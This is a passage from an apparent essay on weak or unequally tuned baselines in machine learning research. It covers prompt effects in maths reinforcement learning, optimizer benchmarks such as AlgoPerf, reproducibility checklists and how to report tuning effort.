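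| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| The words "Math Problem" and the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

With the default prompt, 21% of the answers were unreadable. If those had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been 63%, almost exactly the score the model reached after training that rewarded any answer in a box. Unreadable answers could therefore account for up to 13 points. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails to follow the format has often failed to solve the problem too.

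The "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher, so formatting can't be the whole explanation. Another part is that this model does better when it writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. With the default prompt, it wrote code in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. In a separate test, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points, to about 64%, which suggests the gap isn't only because the problems that invite code are easier.

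The Latin text gives the strangest result in the table. Shao and colleagues mention that randomly picked text doesn't always help, so the 68.8% comes from a prompt that stood out and is somewhat inflated by the winner's curse. Still, it is only two points below the score after training with random rewards.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team's post accompanying the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, acknowledges that sensitivity to prompts leads papers to report different baselines for the same model, which makes the absolute numbers harder to compare. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, without mentioning the gains from a better starting prompt.

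The criticism weakens this paper's main claim less than it weakens claims that a model learned to reason better. Shao and colleagues argue that training mostly brings out abilities the model already had, and a prompt that brings out the same abilities supports their argument. This is compatible with Chandak and colleagues' point that a user could have had much of the gain without any training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Short training mostly changed formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. The untrained model also solved all 29 of the GSM8K problems that it had first got wrong and then got right after training, when it was given 64 tries at each. Only about 24% of those individual tries succeeded, so the training still helps a user who wants one reliable answer.

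A standardised evaluation doesn't guarantee a sound baseline. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' table, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version scores 57.5%. The general-purpose model was probably better at maths than its score suggests but rarely gave answers in a form the grading program could read. Anyone who copied the 3.3% as a starting score could report a large gain from almost any training.

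### Counts from graph learning and differential equations

Weak baseline scores are common in other fields too, though the counts are easy to misread. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers about learning from networks, such as citation networks or molecules. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than what another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset.

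That percentage would be high even if nobody had neglected a baseline. The papers contain about 31 results each. Ritzert uses a two-sided test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a sound result has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck. With 31 independent results, the chance that at least one looks significantly worse is 1 − 0.975³¹, or about 54%. Some results have no counterpart in another paper, which lowers this figure. But Ritzert compares each result with the best one on record, which raises it, because the best of many reports is usually a lucky one. Any difference also counts as significant if neither paper gives a standard deviation.

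Ritzert's measure of severity is more informative:

share of the gap closed = |paper's score − best recorded score| / |paper's score − best score of any method|

Suppose a paper reports 70% for a baseline, another paper had already got 76% with it, and the best method scores 80%. The better baseline score closes 6 of the 10 points between the reported score and the best method. In 38.5% of cases, the better score closed at least half the gap, so the baseline was much closer to the best method than the paper's table showed. A few of these cases may come from papers that used different data splits or metrics, which Ritzert's pipeline can't always detect.

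The problem was less common on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a maintained public leaderboard. Ritzert thinks this is because researchers can easily look up the best known score. A shared benchmark may also help by making results more comparable.

Sometimes the neglected baseline is very simple. On Cornell, a small and widely used dataset, 57.3% of the papers reported no graph method that beat the best known score of an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph. Some of the papers may predate that score, but their writers could have tuned such a network themselves.

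For differential equations, the usual baseline is a numerical solver. According to Stoltz and colleagues, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning was faster than a standard solver and found a weak baseline in 60 of them (79%). A comparison can easily make a solver look slow by running it on a finer grid than it needs. Suppose a network is about as accurate as a solver on a coarse grid, but the comparison runs the solver on a grid four times as fine in both dimensions, with time steps a quarter as long. The solver then does 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much work as it needs to match the network, and the comparison counts that extra work as part of the network's speedup.

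### One kernel, two speed-ups

Chen gives an example with a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The best kernel from a search was 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft and 2.03 times faster than the proper baseline the search started from.

If the final kernel takes 1 millisecond, the naive draft takes 10.6 and the proper baseline takes 2.03. The baseline is already 5.2 times faster than the draft, so the search saved only about 1 of the 9.6 milliseconds between the draft and the final kernel. The 10.6-fold and 2.03-fold speed-ups are both accurate, but only the second measures the search's contribution.

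### Reproducing the published score first

The safest procedure is to rerun the baseline, first in its original setting, with the same data, prompt and scoring program as the paper that introduced it. If the rerun matches the published score, the implementation is probably sound, and the researcher can move it to the new setting and tune it there. The results table should give both the published and reproduced scores, with an explanation of any gap.

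Chen builds a similar check into AutoTuneBench, which has to reproduce published speed-ups to within 10%. One kernel passed, with a ratio of 1.047 between the reproduced and published speed-ups. Others failed, and Chen looked for the reasons instead of adjusting the settings until the numbers agreed. In one case, the standard software already included the optimisation that the published kernel had added, which left less room for improvement.

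For accuracy, the variation between runs gives a better tolerance than a fixed percentage. Suppose the team with the support emails uses a standard method that scored 88.0% on a public set of messages, averaged over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The team's own five runs on that set average 84.5% with the same standard deviation. The standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.4 points, so the gap of 3.5 points is too large to be chance. The team checks its code and finds that it forgot to lower the learning rate during training. After the fix it gets 87.6%, close enough to 88.0% that chance could explain the difference. The team then starts tuning the method on its own emails.

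| | Public messages | Team's emails, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, published | 88.0% | not available |
| Standard method, rerun | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| New method | 88.1% | 84.0% |

If the team had skipped the public messages, it would have unknowingly counted the missing three points as part of its new method's gain.

A gap can also remain after a careful search for bugs. The original code, if available, helps to show whether the new implementation is at fault. The published score may also be wrong, for instance because the settings were chosen on the test data. Until someone finds the cause, a claim of improvement is much safer if the new method beats both the published and the reimplemented score in the original setting.

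Some baselines, such as a very large pretraining run, are too expensive to rerun. A researcher who has to copy the score can at least run a cheaper method from the same paper and check that its score matches the published one. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison happens to include such a check. Their near-copy of ReFT-r1 scored almost the same as the original did in AxBench, so it is fairly safe to compare the copied prompting scores with theirs.

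## Which kind of equality suits which claim

After reproducing a baseline's published score, a researcher still has to decide how much to tune the baseline on the new task, and that depends on what the paper will claim. The paper might claim that the new method is better with default settings, for a given budget, or when fully tuned, and each claim needs a different comparison.

### Five standards

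| Standard | What each method gets | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | the same value of every shared hyperparameter | better as a drop-in replacement at those values |
| Default settings | the values its inventors recommend | better out of the box |
| Equal trials | the same number of configurations | better after that many trials |
| Equal total cost | the same computing time or money, including tuning | better for a given budget |
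| Tuning until more search stops helping | as many trials as it needs | better at its best |

Identical settings suit someone who wants to swap one method for another without changing anything else in a working set-up. They are a poor test of the methods themselves, because a LoRA variant can need a learning rate one tenth of plain LoRA's.

Comparing methods at their default settings suits a claim about users who will train once and have no time to experiment. The new method's inventors have to choose its defaults on other tasks, before the comparison. Otherwise the "defaults" are just the method's best settings on the tasks in the paper. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* uses a partial version of this standard to test algorithms that don't need a learning rate from the user, with their other hyperparameters frozen at defaults.

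Equal numbers of trials are easy to check, but one trial can take far more compute than another. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) also points out that random search may exaggerate the harm from bad settings, because a practitioner would stop the worst runs early and lose little time on them. The paper instead tunes with Hyperband, which stops weak trials early, and measures the total time a user needs to get a good model.

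A full account of cost also includes using the finished system:

total cost = tuning + final training + number of uses × cost per use

If a method needs 70 more GPU-hours of tuning than its baseline but saves one GPU-second per answer, it has saved as much compute as the extra tuning used after 252,000 answers.

If a team tunes each method until more search stops helping, it must use the same stopping rule for all of them. For instance, it could keep doubling the number of trials until the best score improves by less than the variation between random seeds.

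### Two methods that change places

Suppose the team with the support emails has two methods, A and B. A trial takes one hour with A and four hours with B. The table gives the expected best accuracy after a given number of trials.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| 80 | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| 320 | 84.8% | 86.6% |

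A is better with default settings, and B is better after 20 trials each. But if each method gets 20 hours, A has time for 20 trials and B for only five, so A wins, 84.6% to 83.0%. With 80 hours each, B wins, 85.2% to 84.8%. B is also ahead once further search stops helping. A paper could truthfully report any of these results, and each would be useful to a different reader.

### When a general method loses to its special case

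Two studies of optimizers seem to disagree about whether it pays to tune all the hyperparameters of Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Momentum, an older optimizer, keeps a running average *m* of the gradients and changes each weight by −η*m*, where η is the learning rate. Adam also keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradients, and changes each weight by

−α*m* / (√*v* + ε)

α is Adam's learning rate and ε is a number that prevents division by zero, usually 10⁻⁸. If ε is much larger than √*v*, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like momentum with the learning rate α/ε. Momentum is therefore approximately a special case of Adam.

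Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argue that fully tuned Adam should never do worse than fully tuned momentum. Earlier studies had found Adam to be worse, but they had left ε at its default value. Choi and colleagues reproduced some of those results and then widened the hyperparameter search. On one image task, four optimizers then reached nearly the same test error. On another image task and on a language model trained on *War and Peace*, Adam moved from behind momentum or plain gradient descent to first place.

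A claim about methods at their best can be checked when one method is a special case of another. If the more general method clearly loses, the search probably missed some of its good settings. In unlearning, for example, gradient difference with α = 0 is plain gradient ascent, so tuned gradient difference shouldn't lose to gradient ascent on the tuning score.

The good settings may be hard to find, though. For one ImageNet network, Choi and colleagues got their best result with ε = 9,475, nearly a trillion times the usual value. Someone with five trials would be very unlikely to try it.

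In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019) studied limited budgets by running random searches on nine tasks and calculating a tuning curve for each optimizer. On the classification tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate did better on average than tuning all four of its hyperparameters, up to a budget of 16 trials. Across all tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most likely to give the best result at every budget, although full tuning came within 2% to 3% at the largest budgets.

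The two findings are compatible. Given enough trials, tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters can't do worse than tuning one, because the search includes the default values of the other three. But a user who stops after 16 trials may see no benefit. Choi and colleagues' result therefore supports a claim about Adam's best achievable performance, while Sivaprasad and colleagues' result supports one about its performance on a limited tuning budget.

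Both trial counts leave out earlier runs. Choi and colleagues chose a search space for each task after preliminary runs. Sivaprasad and colleagues criticise this as unrealistic for a user with a new problem. They used one set of ranges for every task, but they fitted those ranges to good settings from an earlier, wider search on the benchmark's own tasks. They didn't count that search because, they argue, others can reuse the ranges.

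### A tuning allowance fixed in advance

Dahl and colleagues proposed the AlgoPerf benchmark partly because the proponents of a losing method can always find fault with someone else's comparison. Inventors submit their own training algorithms, and the rules fix the tuning allowance before anyone sees a result. All the algorithms run on the same hardware, and their scores depend on how quickly they reach a target on each of several tasks.

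*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which had two sets of rules. Under "external tuning", the inventors supplied one search space for all tasks. The organisers drew five configurations from it for each task and counted the fastest successful one. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median time. Under "self-tuning", an algorithm got one configuration for all tasks, and any tuning it did while running counted as training time.

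Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, which allowed five trials, and trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning, which tested methods out of the box, but the same entry would have come only eighth under external tuning.

The latest results, from September 2026, show a change in ranking more directly. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 configurations of four optimizers on all nine current tasks. Their score is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. For some unfinished runs, they extrapolated the time needed.

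| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Configurations scoring 0.20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 85% |

NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, is slightly ahead when every task uses the same configuration, though the gap could be noise. Muon is 31% ahead of NAdamW when each task gets its own configuration. With five or fewer random trials, DiLoCo has the highest expected score.

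DiLoCo's low failure rate may be due in large part to its narrow search space. Its learning rates covered a factor of about three, while NAdamW's covered a factor of 500, and DiLoCo's main momentum settings were fixed. A narrow range around good values contains few bad configurations. The first column doesn't quite show out-of-the-box performance, because the researchers chose each configuration on the same nine tasks they used to score it, and these configurations would probably do less well on a new task.

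The 2026 self-tuning leaderboard, a separate test with 13 entries, shows how much a result with fixed settings depends on the values chosen. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of the gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were planned for 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the entry worked almost exactly like a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slower average came twelfth. Changing only Muon's hyperparameters raised its score from 0.31 to 0.42.

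### The cases side by side

The table applies the same question to the cases from earlier sections. "Untested" means nobody has run the comparison that would correct the inequality.

| Case | Unequal resource | Side it favoured | What remained after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model architectures (Melis and colleagues) | tuning | newer architectures | no lead; the LSTM was ahead on two of three text collections |
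| LoRA variants (Lee and colleagues) | learning-rate search | variants | ten methods within 0.84 points on one maths test |
| Pretraining optimizers (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*) | tuning of AdamW | newer optimizers | speed-ups of at most about 1.4, or 1.1 for larger models |
| The Well (Pincha and colleagues) | tuning of published baselines | later methods | untested for the later methods |
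| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | 14 coefficients against one prompt | steering | untested, but prompting won anyway |
| CCS steering (Xenos and colleagues) | search over two extra settings | CCS | 0.22 of a 0.36 lead over difference-in-means |
| Unlearning on TOFU (Dorna and colleagues) | tuning for forgetting and utility but not privacy | methods that happened to stop early | untested |
| Unlearning with BS-S (Li and colleagues) | 25 configurations against 12 for NPO | BS-S | untested |
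| SAE probes (Kantamneni and colleagues) | use of every token | SAE probes | wins on 8.7% of datasets, down from 19.6% |
| High-stakes monitors (McKenzie and colleagues) | extra labels from the target data | probes | untested |
| Debate against one answer (Ferreira and colleagues) | inference compute | debate | no clear lead over nine votes |
| Reinforcement learning for maths (Shao and colleagues) | a prompt that suited the untrained model badly | the trained model | roughly half of a 29-point gain |

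These corrections test different claims. Lee and colleagues' result applies to LoRA methods near their best, so it doesn't show whether a variant with well-chosen default settings would help a user who can do only one run. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of debate with nine votes is closer to testing a claim about a given budget.

### Objections to requiring equality

**Equal trials favour methods with fewer hyperparameters,** because the same number of trials covers less of a larger search space. *DeepOBS* (Schneider, Balles and Hennig, 2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, still recommends giving methods the same computational budget when they have different numbers of hyperparameters. This is right for a claim about performance on a limited budget, because a method that is hard to tune serves a user with few trials less well.

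Treating the same result as evidence about the methods at their best would be unfair. That claim requires tuning both methods until neither improves, with more trials for the one with more hyperparameters. The inventors can also fix most of the hyperparameters and submit the simpler version as the method. Having more hyperparameters isn't always a handicap. Muon had two more than NAdamW by either count in Kasimbeg and colleagues' 2026 results, yet it was well ahead after 100 trials per task.

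**The number of trials doesn't measure how well inventors know their own method.** Much of that knowledge goes into the search space. Suppose each method works well only within a twofold range of learning rates. If the inventors know roughly where that range is for their method and search a threefold range around it, a random trial has about a 63% chance of finding a good value. If they search a 500-fold range for the baseline, the chance is 11%. After five trials each, the chance of having found a good value is 99% for the new method and 44% for the baseline.

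Equal trials can't make up for a poor search range for the baseline, but people who want the baseline to do well can help. A team could ask the baseline's inventors for a range, or take one from a paper that got good results with it. AlgoPerf similarly has each algorithm's inventors supply its search space. Because they can tune as much as they like before submitting, the first competition also tested algorithms on altered versions of the tasks, and a failure there could cancel the score on the original task.

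A critic can always ask for more tuning of the baseline, but the likely benefit shrinks as trials are added. If scores are normally distributed, going from 50 to 100 random trials raises the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of half a point, that is about an eighth of a point, too little to erase a two-point lead. The team should also check that the best values aren't at the edges of the search space, as Choi and colleagues did. After that, a critic who thinks the baseline could do much better should have to name a configuration or a range that the team missed.

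Small groups, including most university groups, don't have enough compute to fully retune every baseline. Scoring one external-tuning entry in the first AlgoPerf competition took about 3,469 hours, or 145 days, on a machine with eight GPUs. But equality doesn't require a large budget. A team with enough compute for 24 trials can give 12 to each method instead of 23 to its own and one to the baseline, and the total compute stays about the same if each trial needs a similar amount. The team would then have evidence for a claim about how the methods compare after 12 tuning trials each, and a group with more compute could test how they compare at their best. If even 12 trials are too many, the team can compare default settings and limit its claim to those.

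The remaining problem is that the new method may already have had hundreds of trials during its development. A small research group can't undo those trials, but it can choose the method's final settings again on a new task with only 12 trials.

**A baseline that its community has tuned for years has an advantage over a new method.** AdamW users, for example, have long shared good settings. An out-of-the-box comparison should include this advantage, because users benefit from it without doing the work themselves, as they do from the instruction training behind AxBench's prompts. If a new method loses that comparison, it isn't yet the better choice for someone who wants to use it with its default settings.

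A loss under equal tuning is weaker evidence about how good a new method could become than about whether to use it today. To study that potential, a team can reasonably give the new method more trials than the baseline, provided they don't present the result as a win under equal tuning. If a new optimizer needs 100 trials to match AdamW with its usual settings, that wouldn't justify switching today, but it could justify more research on better defaults.

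## Reporting how much each method was tuned

Readers can tell which standard a comparison meets only if the paper reports how much tuning each method got. Many papers describe how the new method was tuned but include little or nothing about how the baselines were tuned.

### What papers disclose

In *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024) examined 56 articles that used deep learning to find faults in programs, published at leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. They looked for tuning details in the articles and in any accompanying code.

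| What the article gives | Proposed model | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Some discussion of tuning | 41 (73%) | about 12 (21%) |
| Ranges searched | 14 (25%) | about 3 (5%) |
| Best settings found | 4 (7%) | 0 |

For two baseline entries, the paper gives only the percentage of articles that lack the information, 78% and 94%. The counts above are based on the assumption that both percentages refer to all 56 articles and that the paper rounded them down, as it did with another figure.

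Some researchers may have tuned their baselines without mentioning it, though Mukhtar and colleagues would find that a bit surprising because tuning several baselines can take days or weeks. They found articles that claimed a grid search but published code with only fixed settings. Of the 36 working code repositories, nine included the baselines and five included code for tuning.

Older surveys of other fields found similar gaps. In the 2018 sample that Dodge and colleagues checked, 74% of papers gave the final settings but only 8% gave the limits of the search. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) found that 20 of 87 works didn't mention tuning, and nine more reported tuning by hand without a repeatable procedure.

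The newer evidence is less direct. The closest is probably Lee and colleagues' count of LoRA papers, most of which didn't tune the baseline's learning rate. *RECLAIM* (2026) needed compute estimates for 100 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and could take only 20 directly from the papers. Those estimates cover reproducing a result, and the compute used for tuning is probably even harder to find. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of safety or interpretability papers, but Li and colleagues list configurations for every unlearning method, which shows that such reporting is feasible there.

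### What conference checklists ask

NeurIPS rejects submissions that don't include its checklist. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers state whether the paper specifies the training details, including the hyperparameters and how they chose them. A separate item covers the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results, which "include your new method and baselines". Another covers the total compute and whether the project used more than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments.

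The checklist mentions baselines in its item on code but not in its item on hyperparameters. A careful researcher would apply the hyperparameter item to every method, but someone who documents only the new method's tuning could answer "yes" in good faith. Researchers can also answer "no" with a reason, and that answer is generally not grounds for rejection.

*The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) is the basis for the NeurIPS checklist, and the conference first used a version of it in 2019. The 2020 checklist includes the range of hyperparameters considered and the exact number of training and evaluation runs, while the 2026 guidelines include neither. It doesn't name baselines, but it covers "all reported experimental results", which include baseline scores.

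Two other conferences ask for more. In the checklist completed in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), AAAI asks for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter "during development of the paper", which should include trials the researchers later abandoned. In the checklist completed in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), the AutoML conference asks whether all the methods had the same evaluation protocol and available resources. It also asks for search spaces and tuning results, so it comes closest to asking whether the methods were tuned equally.

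Compliance is hard to measure because researchers fill in the checklists themselves. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Fewer than half of the submissions answered "yes" to the item on the number of search trials, as with only four of the other 18 items. The figure is still probably much higher than the 10% that Dodge and colleagues had found by reading papers from 2018, though some of the "yes" answers may be untrue. About 6% of submissions answered "yes" to everything, and their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues also cite NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers found that only 27.7% did.

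An automatic check hasn't produced a reliable figure either. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, used a language model to compare 234 voluntarily submitted papers with their checklists. It marked at least eight of the 15 items as needing improvement in every paper. But of the 52 survey responses that described problems with the tool, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 reported excessive strictness, so its results are weak evidence of how many papers comply. None of these checks measures how often papers give tuning details for baselines, because none of the checklists has a separate item for that.

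### A complete tuning record

A tuning record is a table that lists, for every method compared, what the researchers searched, how many trials they ran, which data they used and how much compute it took. *Missing-Modality-Aware Graph Neural Network for Cancer Classification* (2025) nearly provides one. The researchers ran 100 trials for every method and five runs of each configuration, and a table lists the search spaces and best values for all methods. The proposed method also has two settings that they kept fixed, and a complete record would include how they chose those values.

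A general assurance about tuning is less useful than the details. *SORA* (2026) states that the search time for many baselines was "equal to or greater than" the time spent on its own model. That is encouraging, but readers need the number of trials and the ranges searched to judge whether the time was well spent.

Suppose the team with the support emails wants a language model to draft helpful replies that never promise a refund. A second model judges whether each reply is acceptable. The team's new steering method gets 74% and a prompt gets 72%. This is the team's tuning record:

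| | Steering (proposed) | Prompting (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | 5 layers × 16 coefficients | wording of one or two sentences |
| Trials in the final search | 80 | 5 |
| Abandoned trials | 20, with an earlier formula for the vector | none |
| Selection data | 500 emails | the same 500 emails |
| Selection rule | most acceptable replies | most acceptable replies |
| Selection scores | best 77.5%, all 100 in a public file | 66%, 69%, 70%, 71%, 74% |
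| Compute for tuning | 50,000 replies, 25 GPU-hours | 2,500 replies, 1.25 GPU-hours |
| Labelled examples | 200 replies, to compute the vector | none |
| Origin of the code or prompt | the team's own code | one published prompt, four by the team |
| Work before the counted search | about six weeks, number of runs unknown | one afternoon |
| Score on 5,000 test emails | 74.0% | 72.0% |

The abandoned trials belong in the record because the team learned from them. Leaving them out would have made the search look a fifth smaller than it was.

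The record gives selection scores as well as test scores because the two can differ greatly. In *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversations, a 20-trial search seemed to improve a classifier by 3 to 4 points on each of three datasets, but the improvement on the test data was 0.17 to 0.78 points. The larger figure compares the search's best selection score with the untuned classifier's test score, so some of the difference may come from easier selection examples. Even so, a reader who saw only the selection scores would greatly overestimate the gain from tuning.

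### Discounting a two-point gain

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain steering's lead. With 5,000 test emails, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, or less if both methods tend to fail on the same emails.

The difference in trials is more serious. The prompts' selection scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 100 is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the best of five, so writing 95 more prompts would raise the best selection score by about 3.9 points.

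Part of that increase would be luck. An accuracy of 70% measured on 500 emails has a standard error of 2.05 points, or a variance of 4.2. The total variance of the prompt scores is 8.5, so about half of it reflects real differences between prompts, and about half of the increase would remain on new emails:

expected discount = 1.35 × 2.9 × (8.5 − 4.2)/8.5 ≈ 2.0 points

That would wipe out steering's lead. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only five scores. The true standard deviation across all the prompts the team might have written could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Steering would keep its lead at the low end, where noise alone could explain the differences between the prompts, but prompting would be well ahead at the high end. A hundred prompts by one person also wouldn't be independent draws, since many would be nearly identical.

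The reader can conclude that steering beat the best of five quickly written prompts, but not that it would beat prompting after an equal search. The team could test that by scoring 95 more prompts, which would take about 24 GPU-hours, slightly less than the steering search took. Because all the steering scores are public, a reader could also use the tuning-curve estimator to see what score steering would have reached with only five trials.

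Steering had two more recorded advantages that are harder to express in points. Steering used 200 labelled replies, some of which could have served as examples in the prompt. The team also worked on steering for six weeks before the counted search began.

### What the record misses

Those six weeks take up one line of the table, but they may have affected the result more than the 100 trials. During that time, someone probably read a few replies, disliked them and changed the formula for the steering vector, which amounts to running a trial without recording a score. If the replies were to the test emails, the test score also no longer measures performance on unseen emails, and the table would not show this.

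Researchers can at least say that an informal search took place. *MetaTT* (2025), which proposes a fine-tuning method, reports a manual grid search, run without fixed random seeds, to find promising regions before the final runs. Readers then know that an earlier search produced the final search space. An estimate such as "between 50 and 200 earlier runs" would be better than an exact count that leaves those runs out.

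Skill is even harder to record. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that accuracy can differ by as much as 5% even between experts, depending on how they tune. Some of that skill involves steps outside the search space, such as recentring the data and stopping training early, which Rendle, Zhang and Koren mention in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. An experienced user may consider these steps too trivial to report, and a newcomer who skips them gets a poor baseline even if the tuning record has no faults.

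The record also covers only one team's tuning. Fregonara and colleagues point out that their estimates of the bias from tuning on test data apply to a single search. Over the years, many groups try ideas on the same benchmark and publish those that score well, so its test set influences which methods enter the literature.

Automatic logging could record some of the missing runs. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that an outside service keep a signed record of each run, including failed and interrupted ones. A paper could then state how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept. They have built a tool for this but acknowledge that it can't record runs made without it. It also can't measure how carefully someone wrote a prompt between two runs.

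### Preregistration and tuning by a third party

If the team preregistered the comparison, it would publish its search spaces, numbers of trials, selection rule and test set before the runs that count toward the result. It could no longer stop tuning the prompt because steering was ahead, or extend the steering search because steering was behind. A reviewer could also object to trying only five prompts but 80 steering configurations while there was still time to change the plan.

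The main drawback of preregistration is that it reduces flexibility. If the best coefficient is at the edge of the planned range, the team should be able to widen the range. The plan can allow this with a rule that applies to both methods, such as 20 more trials for any method whose best setting is at an edge. Preregistration doesn't undo the six weeks of earlier work, and Keita and Homan note that it fixes the plan but doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from following it.

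Having a third party tune both methods addresses the conflict of interest more directly. That group could get search ranges or sample prompts from people who know each method well, and spend the same effort on both. The result would also show how well steering works for people who didn't invent it. For the email comparison, 100 trials per method would take about 50 GPU-hours and perhaps a few days of someone's time. Comparing training algorithms, as in the AlgoPerf competition, takes far more resources.

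A neutral group can still tune a method badly if it lacks experience with that method, so each method's proponents should be able to inspect the set-up before the final scores are known. Competitions are an established way to organise this. NeurIPS asks people proposing a competition whether its baselines are credible and whether limits on compute or model size give groups with fewer resources a fair chance.

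Ordinary reproduction studies don't necessarily show how much the baselines were tuned. *ReproBridge* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing published results, covers 1,463 measurements from 36 papers at ICML, another large machine learning conference. It includes only measurements of each paper's own method, so a paper could pass such a check completely even if its baselines were hardly tuned.
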